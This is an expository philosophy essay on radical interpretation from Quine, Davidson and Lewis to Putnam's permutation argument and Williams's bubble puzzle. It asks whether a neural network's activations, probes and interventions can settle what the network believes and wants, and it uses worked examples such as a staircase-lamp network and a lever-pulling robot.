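# Radical interpretation from a network's activations instead of its behavior

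## The interpreter's problem, from behavior and from inside

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone means, believes and wants, starting with no knowledge of these. The American philosopher Donald Davidson named it in 1973. He took the idea from his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who in 1960 had described a narrower task, radical translation, in which a linguist translates an unknown language from its speakers' behavior alone. Both concluded that the task has no single right answer, because several conflicting accounts of the speaker fit all the behavior an interpreter could collect.

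Propositional attitudes are attitudes toward something's being so, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the rain to stop. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, hold that having such an attitude is nothing more than being correctly interpretable as having it. So if two conflicting interpretations of a person are equally correct, an interpretationist cannot appeal to any deeper fact about the person's attitudes to choose between them.

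Quine and Davidson had human speakers in mind. The operators of an artificial neural network, by contrast, can record every number it computes, change any of them, and run it again. Whether this access eliminates rival interpretations or only adds evidence that fits just as many depends on how the rivals arise.

### The field linguist

Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or a bilingual guide. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess, then tests it. Once the linguist has worked out which local words signal yes and no, they can point at other rabbits, or at an owl, and ask "Gavagai?" The speaker assents for the rabbits and dissents for the owl. After enough trials, the linguist knows which stimulations prompt assent and which prompt dissent. Quine called these two sets together the sentence's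 stimulus meaning, and "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same one.

In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, a second linguist does the same work with another member of the tribe and writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an attached part of one, so every assent and dissent that supports the first dictionary also supports the second. "Rabbit time-slice", meaning a momentary stage of a rabbit's life, fits the evidence equally well. More trials won't decide between these translations, because Quine's claim covers everything speakers are disposed to say, including in situations that never come up.

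Quine argued that a linguist can't determine whether "gavagai" means rabbit or rabbit-part by questioning speakers. The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to mean that the word stands for the whole animal. But the question contains a local phrase that the linguist has translated as "is the same as". A linguist who prefers rabbit-parts will translate that phrase as "is part of the same rabbit as", which also makes yes the correct answer. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the objection to Quine, and Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that the translator can always adjust the dictionary again. The adjusted dictionaries get very strange. The real disagreement is over whether strangeness counts against a translation's truth or only its convenience, and speakers' answers have no bearing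 on that.

The rabbit dictionaries differ on what a word means but not on when the whole sentence is true. A general proof called the permutation argument shows how to construct such rivals systematically. Quine thought the problem extended to whole sentences. Suppose two theories of the world, A and B, match on everything observable but differ about what lies behind it. Two linguists who both accept A could translate the speaker's theoretical talk differently, one as A and the other as B, and the speaker's assent and dissent would not count against either translation. The same sentence could then be true in one translation and false in the other. Robert Kirk objected that the argument works only for someone who already grants that a translation is correct if it matches the observation sentences.

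The claim so far is that several translations fit the evidence. It is a stronger claim that none of them is the right one. Evidence underdetermines the choice between hypotheses when it fits several of them, though one may still be true. Boot prints in the snow, for example, may fit two neighbors who own the same boots, even though only one of them walked there. The choice is indeterminate when no fact makes one of the fitting hypotheses the true one. The text of *Hamlet* is consistent with the prince having an even or an odd number of hairs on his head, and because he is fictional, no fact settles which.

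Noam Chomsky complained that Quine had established only underdetermination. Physical theory is underdetermined too, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables. Quine answered that even if we settled on one total theory of nature and fixed every truth in it, both translations would still fit. As a strict physicalist, he held that where the physical facts don't fix the facts about a subject, there are none to fix, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. But this inference needs Kirk's premise, that the physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about what speakers do. Quine openly accepted that premise, holding that there was nothing in meaning "beyond what is to be gleaned from overt behavior in observable circumstances". Someone who rejects it can accept everything Quine says about the rabbit and still think that most of the relevant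 physical facts have yet to be examined.

### Davidson's unknowns

Davidson's interpreter has to produce a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of the speaker's language is true. For example, "Es regnet", as spoken by a German speaker, is true if and only if it is raining. These truth conditions must all follow from a finite set of rules about words and how they combine.

Davidson also let the interpreter know one thing about the speaker's mind: which sentences she holds true, and when. The interpreter might observe, for example, that she holds "Es regnet" true when rain is falling near her. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* takes up. The speaker accepts the sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes. An interpreter who knew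 either her meaning or her belief could work out the other, but the interpreter starts with neither.

Davidson's example is a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by the word and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Both accounts fit what she says, and Davidson thought no fact favors one over the other.

The interpreter needs the principle of charity to get started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into two assumptions. The first, coherence, is that the speaker's beliefs fit together rationally. The second, correspondence, is that in the most basic cases her beliefs are about whatever in her surroundings causes them. Once the interpreter has provisionally assigned her beliefs, he can make a first guess at what "Es regnet" means when she says it in the rain. After making a number of such guesses, he can correct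 the beliefs, sometimes by attributing a mistake to her, and use the corrected beliefs to improve the meanings. He repeats this until the beliefs and meanings settle.

An interpreter applies the principle of charity out of necessity rather than kindness, because a creature in whose behavior they can find no consistency gives them nothing to interpret. *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides 2025) makes this point again. The drawback is that much of the interpreter's own outlook ends up in the interpretation. That is probably tolerable between two humans, but it is less clear what an interpreter should assume about a system with a very different history.

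Desire is a third unknown. Marcia Cavell, introducing Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004), describes belief, meaning and valuing as entwined, with desire the most basic attitude in the process. An action depends on both belief and desire, just as an utterance depends on both belief and meaning. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want shade. Davidson, in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, denies that anyone can analyze belief, desire or meaning in terms of the other two, so an interpreter cannot eliminate one of the unknowns by definition.

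Davidson agreed with Quine that more than one theory will always fit, but this troubled him much less. He compared the rival theories to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures without making the temperatures any less real. Commentators disagree about what this commits him to. On the reading in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson's indeterminacy is only a problem about knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it comes from the nature of meaning and belief, which are patterns across the whole of a speaker's behavior. The second reading suits the comparison better, because someone who knows both scales is not missing any fact about the temperature. The emerald example fits the comparison less well on either reading, because the two accounts of the speaker conflict over whether she has made a mistake, while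 the two scales never conflict over whether water is boiling.

### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, removed the restriction to behavior. His interpreter must understand a man named Karl, given every physical fact about him, which Lewis calls P. P includes how Karl moves, what light and sound he takes in and gives off, and the same facts about each of his material parts, down to the masses and charges of his particles. It also includes his physical history and the causal and counterfactual dependences among all these facts. The interpreter must use P to "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs and desires, as he would express them and as the interpreter would, and the meanings of his sentences.

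Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to ask how, and how far, the physical facts about Karl (P) determine what he believes, wants and means, not to propose a method for getting to know people. He presupposed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in their attitudes, and that indeterminacy begins exactly where P no longer determines the answer.

The change matters because Quine's argument does not automatically survive it. A translation that fits all of Karl's dispositions to speak has passed every test Quine recognized. It could still fail against P, for instance if it credits Karl with a chain of reasoning and no process in his head has the corresponding steps. Whoever wants to show that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate must find rivals that fit the inside as well. (Quine and Davidson each had reasons to expect little help from the brain.)

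An interpreter who has the internal facts still needs a rule for using them. Lewis listed six principles that a correct interpretation must more or less satisfy.

| Principle | What it requires | Physical facts it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his circumstances | His history of evidence and training |
| Rationalization | Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does | His bodily movements |
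| Truthfulness | Karl's attitudes fit a convention of speaking truthfully in his language | None directly |
| Generativity | Finite and reasonably simple rules yield the meanings of his sentences | None |
| Manifestation | Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say | His dispositions to speak |
| Triangle | Karl's attitudes are the same in his language as in the interpreter's | None directly |

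The right-hand column shows, surprisingly, that none of the six principles mentions Karl's neurons, even though P includes them. Three of the principles draw on P, but only on his history, movements and speech. Lewis also insisted that the principles come from common-sense platitudes about persons, and he excluded specialized science because he thought it would change the subject. An opponent could therefore accept all of P and all six principles and still ask which principle the inside of Karl's head is supposed to satisfy.

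Nine years later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) gave internal states a larger part. He now took the subject of interpretation to be Karl's kind, across many individuals and times and in circumstances that might have arisen. The interpreter needs a scheme that assigns attitudes to total physical states, preferably by identifying particular attitudes with particular partial states. Lewis's example is a mass-produced pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of its causal role in how the 58C works. A faulty unit in the same state also has the number in its register, even if the state no longer plays its normal role there. Here an internal state gets its content from what it does among other internal states, which is much closer to how researchers treat the parts of a neural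 network.

Lewis accepted that some indeterminacy would remain. Quine's examples convinced him that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of the words in them. He also accepted that where no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, different compromises may tie, as they might for the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and yet differ about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he wrote, the proof would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He rightly called this a credo, since no example could refute it, but it still gives his opponents and followers a reason to examine the list of constraints.

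### From Karl to a network

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds a computational version of radical interpretation to Davidson's behavioral version and Lewis's physical one. The interpreter works out a system's propositional attitudes from the algorithm it runs, the states it passes through, and relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the starting facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history.

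To make these terms concrete, suppose a network small enough to check by hand controls a staircase lamp that has a switch at each end of the stairs. The lamp should be on when exactly one switch is up. Each switch gives the network an input of 1 when up and 0 when down. The first internal unit adds the two inputs. The second adds them, subtracts 1, and gives 0 if the result is negative. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's, and the lamp is on when the output is above zero.

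| Switches | First unit | Second unit | Output | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| One up | 1 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Both up | 2 | 1 | 0 | Off |

The weights are the stored numbers that determine how the network computes everything else. Here they include the subtracted 1 and the factor of minus two. In a real network, training sets the weights, and they don't change while the network runs. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing one input, such as the 2 and the 1 in the bottom row. Chalmers matches weights and activations with two kinds of attitude. A judgment someone is actively making would show up in the activations, while a standing belief, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights.

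A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. A probe trained on the second unit to detect that both switches are up will learn a cutoff between 0 and 1 and make no errors. A probe trained on the first unit can also be perfectly accurate, with a cutoff between 1 and 2. Judged by probe accuracy, both units carry the information that both switches are up.

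In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal state and observes what changes downstream. With both switches up, forcing the second unit from 1 to 0 raises the output to 2, and the lamp comes on, as it does when only one switch is up. If the second unit is restored and the first is forced from 2 to 1, its value for a single switch, the output is minus 1 and the lamp stays off. The two probes were equally accurate, yet only changing the second unit by itself makes the network behave as though one switch were down.

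This is why Chalmers gives more weight to probes that come with interventions. His example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activity whether a black tile was on a given square. When the researchers changed that activity to the pattern for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second system takes in the computational facts about an AI and outputs a running list of its attitudes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning the game, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. No real interpreter has all of P for a human being. This didn't matter to Lewis, because he was asking what fixes Karl's attitudes, not how anyone could find them out.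 But people can know nearly all the computational facts about a neural network, so finding out its attitudes becomes a practical task. Chalmers says that no broad and reliable technique for thought logging exists yet. One obstacle is that training a probe requires already knowing when the property in question holds. That is easy for tiles on a board, but he sees no obvious way to do it for goals without independent information about what the goals are.

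One answer to the question about access is that internal states add constraints on interpretation. Someone who saw only the staircase network's switches and lamp might suppose that the network stores a list of switch positions and looks up the right response to each. That account fits the behavior perfectly, but examining the two units shows that the network stores no such list. If enough rival interpretations fail in this way, Lewis's larger body of evidence can settle which interpretation is correct, which Quine thought no evidence could do.

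The other answer is that activations are more uninterpreted data. Nothing in the table shows that the inputs represent switches. The same weights could flag disagreement between two referees voting yes or no, with identical activations and intervention effects. An interpreter with unlabeled white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the algorithm but not of what any part of it means, cannot tell whether the network represents lamps or referees. Following the wires out to the staircase would settle that question, which is presumably why Chalmers includes the environment. But the linguist could also see the environment, including the rabbit, and still could not settle on one translation.

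## How swapping reference leaves all the evidence in place

The rabbit-part dictionary fits the evidence because a rabbit's parts are usually attached to each other. The permutation argument doesn't depend on any such fact. It takes any interpretation that fits the evidence and changes what the words stand for, which gives a second interpretation on which exactly the same sentences are true. A permutation rearranges the members of a collection among their own places, with exactly one member in each place.

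### One name and one predicate

Asa, Beth and Cal are camping in three tents around a fire. Beth's tent is on Asa's left, Cal's is on Beth's left, and Asa's is on Cal's left. Their language has one name, "Asa", and one predicate, "snores", so it has one short sentence, "Asa snores". On the ordinary interpretation, "Asa" refers to Asa and "snores" applies to whoever snores.

Let f be the permutation that takes Asa to Beth, Beth to Cal, and Cal to Asa. The swapped interpretation applies f to what both words pick out, so "Asa" now refers to Beth, and "snores" is true of anyone whose neighbor on the right snores. If Asa and Cal are snoring, "snores" is now true of Beth and Asa, so "Asa snores" is still true. With three campers, there are only eight combinations of who is snoring to check.

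| Who snores | Whom "snores" applies to after the swap | Is Beth among them? | Does Asa snore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | No | No |
| Asa | Beth | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Cal | No | No |
| Cal | Asa | No | No |
| Asa and Beth | Beth and Cal | Yes | Yes |
| Asa and Cal | Beth and Asa | Yes | Yes |
| Beth and Cal | Cal and Asa | No | No |
| All three | All three | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns always agree. To prove this, let a be the thing the name refers to, E the set of things the predicate applies to, and f(E) the set obtained by applying f to every member of E. Then f(a) is in f(E) exactly when a is in E. If a is in E, f(a) is in f(E) by definition. Conversely, if f(a) is in f(E), then f(a) = f(x) for some x in E. Since f never maps two different things to the same thing, x must be a, so a is in E.

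Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, introduces the idea with a looser swap, on which "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend and "runs" applies to the best friend of anyone who runs. If Beth is best friend to both Asa and Cal, and only Cal runs, then "Asa runs" is false on the original interpretation but true on the swapped one. Williams's general construction rules out such cases by using a one-to-one mapping.

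Both words also have to be reinterpreted together. If "Asa" refers to Beth but "snores" keeps its ordinary meaning, "Asa snores" is true when Beth snores, and the speakers' answers will soon conflict with that reading.

The swap also preserves the truth values of longer sentences. A predicate such as "is louder than" applies to ordered pairs, so the swap applies f to both members of each pair. "Not" and "and" depend only on whether the sentences they apply to are true. "Someone snores" is true when E has a member, which is exactly when f(E) has one. "Everyone snores" also keeps its truth value, because f maps the full set of campers onto itself. "Is the same as" keeps its ordinary meaning, since f(a) and f(b) are the same thing exactly when a and b are. Quine's linguist had to retranslate that phrase to keep rabbit-parts as a possible interpretation, because one rabbit has many parts, but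 a permutation requires no such change.

### Quine's proxy functions

Quine (1969), in *Ontological Relativity and Other Essays*, based an argument about reference on mappings of this kind, which he called proxy functions. A proxy function assigns each object a unique proxy, and the interpreter then takes each general term to be true of the proxies of the objects it was true of before. For example, the proxy of each whole number could be the next number up. "5" then refers to 6, "is prime" applies to any number one greater than a prime, and "5 is prime" is still true.

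In one of Quine's examples, words that referred to a physical object refer instead to its complement, meaning all of space and time outside it. "Rabbit" then applies to the universe minus a rabbit, and "white" applies to the complements of white things. Speakers assent to "That rabbit is white" in exactly the same situations as before. Quine concluded that reference is inscrutable. Nimtz (2005) stresses in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that this means reference is indeterminate, not just hard to discover.

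In *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (1994), Reynolds objected that proxy functions don't preserve the relations to experience that Quine said they did. Quine thought they did because he tied experience to whole sentences, and a rabbit in plain view prompts assent to the same sentence whatever its words refer to. But the light that reaches the speaker's eyes comes from the rabbit, not from its complement, the rest of the universe. Anyone who counts such links between single words and things as evidence about reference can tell the rabbit from its complement.

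### Cats, cherries and possible worlds

An interpretation should also be right about when a sentence would be true if things were different. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam extended the argument to all possible worlds, the complete ways things could have been. He reinterpreted "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.

| What the world is like | "Cat" applies to | "Mat" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" after the swap |
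|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True |
| A cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False, as no cherry is on a quark |

Every possible world belongs to exactly one row, and the actual world belongs to the top one. In each row the sentence has the same truth value as in ordinary English, so its truth conditions, understood as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, are unchanged.

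This covers only one sentence. "Some cat has fur" would be false in the actual world unless "has fur" were reinterpreted as well. Putnam's theorem, which he proved in an appendix, covers all of a language's predicates at once. Suppose an interpretation says what each predicate applies to in each possible world, and that in at least one world some predicate applies to some things but not to everything. Then a different interpretation makes exactly the same sentences true in every possible world.

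The proof repeats the campers' swap one world at a time. In a world where some predicate applies to some things but not all, we permute the things that exist there so that at least one thing the predicate applies to takes the place of something it doesn't apply to. In any other world, we leave everything where it is. We then reinterpret every predicate so that, in each world, it applies to the shuffled version of its old set. By the reasoning already given, the same sentences are true in each world as before, so every sentence keeps its truth conditions. The interpretations still differ, because in at least one world a predicate now applies to something it didn't apply to before.

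Using a separate permutation for each world avoids a problem that Williams raises for using the same one in every world. If that permutation takes Asa to Beth, then in a world where Asa exists and Beth doesn't, "Asa runs" could be true on the ordinary interpretation and false on the swapped one. Williams adds that this problem wouldn't rule out every alternative to ordinary reference anyway, because Asa's proxy could be the set whose only member is Asa, or a number, if numbers exist in every world.

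Williams shows how much the interpreter's vocabulary matters to the complaint that nobody means anything as contrived as cherries-or-cats-depending. If the interpreter has a name, "Fasa", for Asa's proxy, and a single verb, "fruns", for the swapped version of "runs", the rules of the swapped theory are exactly as short as the ordinary ones. Calling them contrived therefore requires a standard that doesn't depend on vocabulary, such as Lewis's claim that some properties are more natural than others.

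The meanings of sentences can settle which words are synonymous without settling what any word stands for. Kupffer (2008), in *An Unintentional Defense of the Indeterminacy of Meaning?*, illustrates a theorem by Wilfrid Hodges with a language of four sentences. Pa and Pb both mean a certain apple, while Qa and Qb both mean a certain pear. If two words are synonymous exactly when exchanging them never changes what a sentence means, then a and b are synonymous, and P and Q are not. This settles every question of synonymy in the language, though a and b could still differ in meaning if the language grew. It doesn't settle what any of the words stands for. Markus Werning, whom Kupffer is criticizing, counted meaning as determinate once the pattern of synonymy is fixed. Permuting what words refer to preserves that pattern, so by his standard it doesn't make meaning indeterminate, but most people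 would also want a determinate meaning to settle that "cat" refers to cats.

### The premise the theorem doesn't prove

Nobody disputes Putnam's theorem, which is mathematics. But concluding from it that reference is inscrutable requires a further assumption, which Henry Jackman calls the Permutation Principle. Roughly, if a theory of what a speaker's sentences mean satisfies all the evidence, so does any permuted version of it. Davidson said that the conclusion requires this principle, but Jackman doubts that Davidson's method of interpretation commits him to it.

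Williams finds a place where the assumption might fail. Davidson's interpreter wants a theory from which each sentence's truth conditions follow step by step. The ordinary theory implies that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs. The swapped theory implies that the sentence is true if and only if there is an x such that f(x) = f(Asa) and x runs. Since f is one-to-one, the two conditions are equivalent, but a strict interpreter could insist on the shorter one.

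The short and long conditions hold in the same cases, so speakers who accept "Asa runs" when Asa runs also accept it when the longer condition holds. The interpreter has to choose which regularity to write down before considering any theory, so the indeterminacy remains but arises earlier. Perhaps only the short regularity is a genuine law about speakers, but watching them won't show that.

Accepting the difference as harmless also creates a problem. Williams argues in *Permutations and Foster Problems* that the principle that lets permuted theories in also revives an old difficulty for Davidson, which is that a theory can state correct truth conditions without giving the meanings of the sentences.

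### What happens to a goal

Suppose a system stores the sentence "A cat is on a mat" and acts to make it true. On the ordinary interpretation, the system wants a cat on a mat. On Putnam's interpretation, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees, so the system seems to want a cherry on a tree.

Under the swapped interpretation, the system still would not settle for an orchard, because what "cat" applies to changes from one world to another. A world where the cherry trees are laden and every mat is bare belongs to the bottom row of Putnam's table, where the sentence is false, so the system's goal is unmet on both interpretations. In a world where a cat is on a mat and the trees have no cherries, the goal is met on both.

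If a goal is the set of possible worlds that would satisfy it, the two interpretations attribute the same goal. They also rank several goals the same way, because each goal keeps its set of worlds. Testing the system in bizarre circumstances won't separate the interpretations, because the theorem covers every circumstance. So this argument alone does not show that a system's goals are indeterminate.

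Goals can be distinguished more finely than by their truth conditions. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) separates truth conditions from structured propositions, which have parts corresponding to the parts of a sentence, and points out that one might be determinate while the other is not. Suppose a system wants Asa to sleep quietly. If we reinterpret this goal using the campers' swap, the system wants Beth to be the person whom f pairs with a quiet sleeper. These are different structured propositions with the same truth conditions, so an interpreter who asks whom the goal is about will get two answers. The difference may matter to someone who wants to know whether the system cares about Asa in particular, but it gives no reason for concern to someone who wants to know what the system will try to bring about.

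All this assumes that the interpreter applies the swap to every word the system uses, in its beliefs as well as its goals, because swapping in only one of them would produce nonsense. It also assumes that the truth conditions of whole sentences are already settled, so the swap can't produce rival interpretations that disagree about which outcome a system wants. Those have to arise in another way, for instance by attributing different beliefs to the system and adjusting its desires to compensate.

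### Davidson's scales

Davidson accepted that reference is inscrutable in "The Inscrutability of Reference", a 1979 essay reprinted in *Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation* (1984). He saw no grounds for saying that "Londres" refers to London rather than Sydney, provided the rest of the theory compensates. Bennett (1985) explains in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation* that Davidson did not think this made what exists depend on the language. But Davidson still had to explain how both assignments could be acceptable, since London isn't Sydney. He answered that an utterance belongs to more than one language, so we can take it as belonging to one in which "Londres" refers to London or to another in which it refers to Sydney.

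In other essays, Davidson tries to make this less alarming by comparing it to a change of temperature scale. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes a 1974 version about preferences. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, so do -17, -2 and 13. The numbers record only the order of the options and the relative gaps between them, and in each list the two gaps are equal. The temperature version dates from 1989. Switching a kitchen from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the reading for boiling water from 100 to 212. It also changes the number at which the cook says "boiling" from 100 to 212, so the cook says it at the same moments. This is nearly the same as the campers' swap, with numbers in place of people. Unlike the two accounts of the emerald speaker, permuted theories never disagree about who is mistaken.

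Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig objected that several scales can fit the same temperatures only because numbers are richer than temperatures. For example, twenty is twice ten, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. But an interpreter measures one language with another, and the two may be the same language, which can't be richer than itself. Gross (2012), in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, replies that they give no general reason why the measuring structure has to be richer. He seems to be right, because a ring of twelve identical beads can be matched to another such ring in twelve ways by rotating it, even though neither ring is richer.

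Williams raises a harder question about the languages that are supposed to serve as the scales. What makes a name refer to Ada in one language and to her proxy in the other? Facts about the speaker can't explain the difference, because they are all the same in both cases. We could identify a language as the one that a given theory describes, but then the theory would be trivially correct about it and would need no evidence. Davidson and Quine both held that non-semantic facts fix what words refer to, so an unexplained difference in reference is especially awkward for them.

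A defender can reply that the evidence also fixes the water's temperature without fixing whether it reads 100 or 212, because people choose the scale. That is fair, but it makes reference part of the interpreter's descriptive scheme instead of a relation between the speaker's words and the world. Davidson came close to saying this when he wrote that choosing a language fixes only "the way we answer questions about reference, not reference itself". Williams suggests that Davidson should have gone further and treated rules of reference as tools, which don't have to be true as long as they yield the right truth conditions. Hartry Field had compared our preference for ordinary reference over its permuted alternatives to the convention of driving on the right.

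This concession gives up little if reference matters only through whole sentences. Williams discusses a possible exception, adapted from Robert Stainton. Someone planning the seating for a meeting points at one chair after another and says "the boss", then "a representative from the faculty board", then "Ada". The listeners learn who sits where, apparently without hearing a sentence. If the speaker means each phrase as shorthand for a sentence such as "Ada sits here", reference still matters only through whole sentences. Stainton thinks the phrases aren't shorthand. If he is right, explaining what the speaker did may require saying whom she took "Ada" to refer to.

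## How different beliefs and desires produce the same choices

A strange belief can make up for a strange desire, so two interpretations that assign an agent different beliefs and desires can fit the same choices. Unlike interpretations that differ only by a swap of reference, these can differ on what the agent is trying to bring about.

### A robot with two levers

A cleaning robot can pull lever L or lever R, and it always pulls L. It may want the room clean and think L is the better way to clean it, or it may want the room dirty and think L is the better way to dirty it.

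Decision theorists calculate an option's expected utility by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the probability the agent gives it, then adding up the results. A rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose the robot assigns a value of 1 to the outcome it wants and 0 to the other.

| Interpretation | Probabilities under L | Probabilities under R | Expected utility of L | Expected utility of R |
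|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the room clean | Clean 0.9, dirty 0.1 | Clean 0.3, dirty 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Wants the room dirty | Dirty 0.9, clean 0.1 | Dirty 0.3, clean 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

L leads by 0.6 on both interpretations, so both predict that the robot will pull L. They also give the same prediction of how much extra effort it would take to make the robot switch if L became stiff.

The choices stop matching once the robot can see the room. Suppose the robot that wants dirt starts out 99 percent sure that L dirties the room nine times in ten and R three times in ten, and gives a 1 percent chance that the levers clean the room at those rates instead. It pulls L three times and sees a clean floor each time. A clean floor is nine times likelier if L cleans than if L dirties, so three clean floors multiply the odds that the levers clean by 729. The robot should now be about 88 percent sure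 that they clean. The chance of dirt is then about 0.20 under L and 0.65 under R, so it should switch to R. A robot that keeps pulling L through a hundred clean floors either wants the room clean or isn't learning from what it sees.

An interpreter could defend the inverted reading by inverting perception as well, so that seeing a clean floor counts as evidence of dirt. Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, rules this out by giving the interpreter the contents of the agent's perceptions and choices at the start. He is interested in rival interpretations that remain possible even then.

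### Swapping whole worlds

Suppose there is a sealed loft above the room, which the robot can neither see nor clean. The robot wants the room and the loft both clean, and whichever lever it pulls, it is 90 percent sure that the loft is clean. Now exchange every world with a clean loft for the world that differs only in having a filthy one, and move the robot's probabilities and values along with the worlds. If the robot pulls L, the result is this:

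| Room | Loft | Original probability | Original value | Swapped probability | Swapped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.81 | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Clean | Filthy | 0.09 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Dirty | Clean | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dirty | Filthy | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The expected utilities of L and R are 0.81 and 0.27, both before and after the swap. On the swapped interpretation, the robot wants a clean room under a filthy loft and is 90 percent sure that the loft is filthy. Looking at the room won't correct this interpretation, because both interpretations attribute the same beliefs about the room to the robot.

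The general proof is short. Let C(w) be the probability an agent gives to world w, and V(w) the value it places on w. Let σ be a permutation of the worlds that only ever exchanges worlds in which the agent has the same evidence and does the same thing. The swapped interpretation is then

C′(σ(w)) = C(w) and V′(σ(w)) = V(w).

When an agent with evidence E considers action A, the expected utility of A is the sum of C(w)V(w) divided by the sum of C(w), with both sums taken over the worlds where E and A hold. Since σ never moves a world into or out of that set, both sums have the same terms in a different order under the swapped interpretation, so every action keeps its expected utility, whatever the agent has learned.

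Unlike Putnam's permutations, this swap changes which worlds satisfy the robot's goal. A world with a clean room and a filthy loft satisfies that goal under one interpretation but not the other.

Lewis gave this argument in 1983, in a passage Weatherson quotes in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*. Lewis called two worlds equivalent if the subject's evidence and behavior are the same in both. He pointed out that any decent world is equivalent to worlds where the unobserved part defies all past experience, and to worlds where everything unobserved is "horrendously nasty". By swapping equivalent worlds, an interpreter can describe a sensible person as someone who expects the rest of the universe to be nasty, or who hopes it is.

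### The bubble puzzle

Williams turned Lewis's sketch into a full argument, which he calls the bubble puzzle and revisits in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich in a world much like ours and believes he lives in one. The rival explanation is that he believes things behave normally only in a bubble a few hundred miles across, wants to be rich in a world like that, gives normal worlds almost no probability, and doesn't care what happens in them. Hitting the seesaw is rational under both explanations.

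To show that this works for everything Karl might do, Williams sorts the possible worlds into cells. Two worlds are in the same cell if no evidence Karl could receive and no action he could take distinguishes them. An action's expected utility is the average value of the cells in which he performs it, weighted by each cell's total probability. New evidence removes whole cells and scales up the probabilities of the rest, but doesn't change the relative probabilities of the worlds inside each remaining cell. So if two interpretations agree on the total probability and average value of every cell, they agree on all of Karl's choices after any evidence.

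Besides exchanging worlds in pairs, an interpreter could concentrate a cell's whole probability on one world, spread it evenly, or say that Karl has no attitudes about differences within the cell. An interpreter can also leave out Karl's actual desires. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe used wanting a saucer of mud as an example of a desire that makes no sense without further explanation. Suppose Karl always takes coffee when someone offers him coffee or water. He can see that it is coffee, so an interpreter can't say that he mistakes it for mud. But an interpreter can say that he doesn't care about coffee, wants there to be a saucer of mud on a shelf in another galaxy, and believes that one appears there whenever he drinks coffee. Nothing he will ever see counts against that belief. Interpretations that fit what the agent perceives disagree only about things it never observes, but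 those can include the thing it ultimately wants.

The size of the bubble depends on what Karl's evidence and actions are about. If he is in a windowless room, it might end at the walls. If he is looking at the stars and his evidence is about the stars, the bubble has to include them. If his evidence is only about patterns of color in his visual field, the bubble includes only Karl. The bubble always has an edge, because some events, such as the death of a fly on Alpha Centauri, are beyond anyone's control.

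Williams checked whether the puzzle depends on oversimplified rules of learning. People rarely become certain of anything by looking, so he let experience make Karl 90 percent confident of something instead of sure, and the proof still worked. The proof might fail if experience bears directly on the swapped worlds. If friends tell Karl that he lives in a bubble, perhaps he should simply give the idea a probability of 0.0001. Then his evidence would distinguish bubble worlds from normal ones, and the interpreter could no longer exchange them. Williams doubts that anyone can defend a theory of evidence on which this happens often enough to help solve the puzzle.

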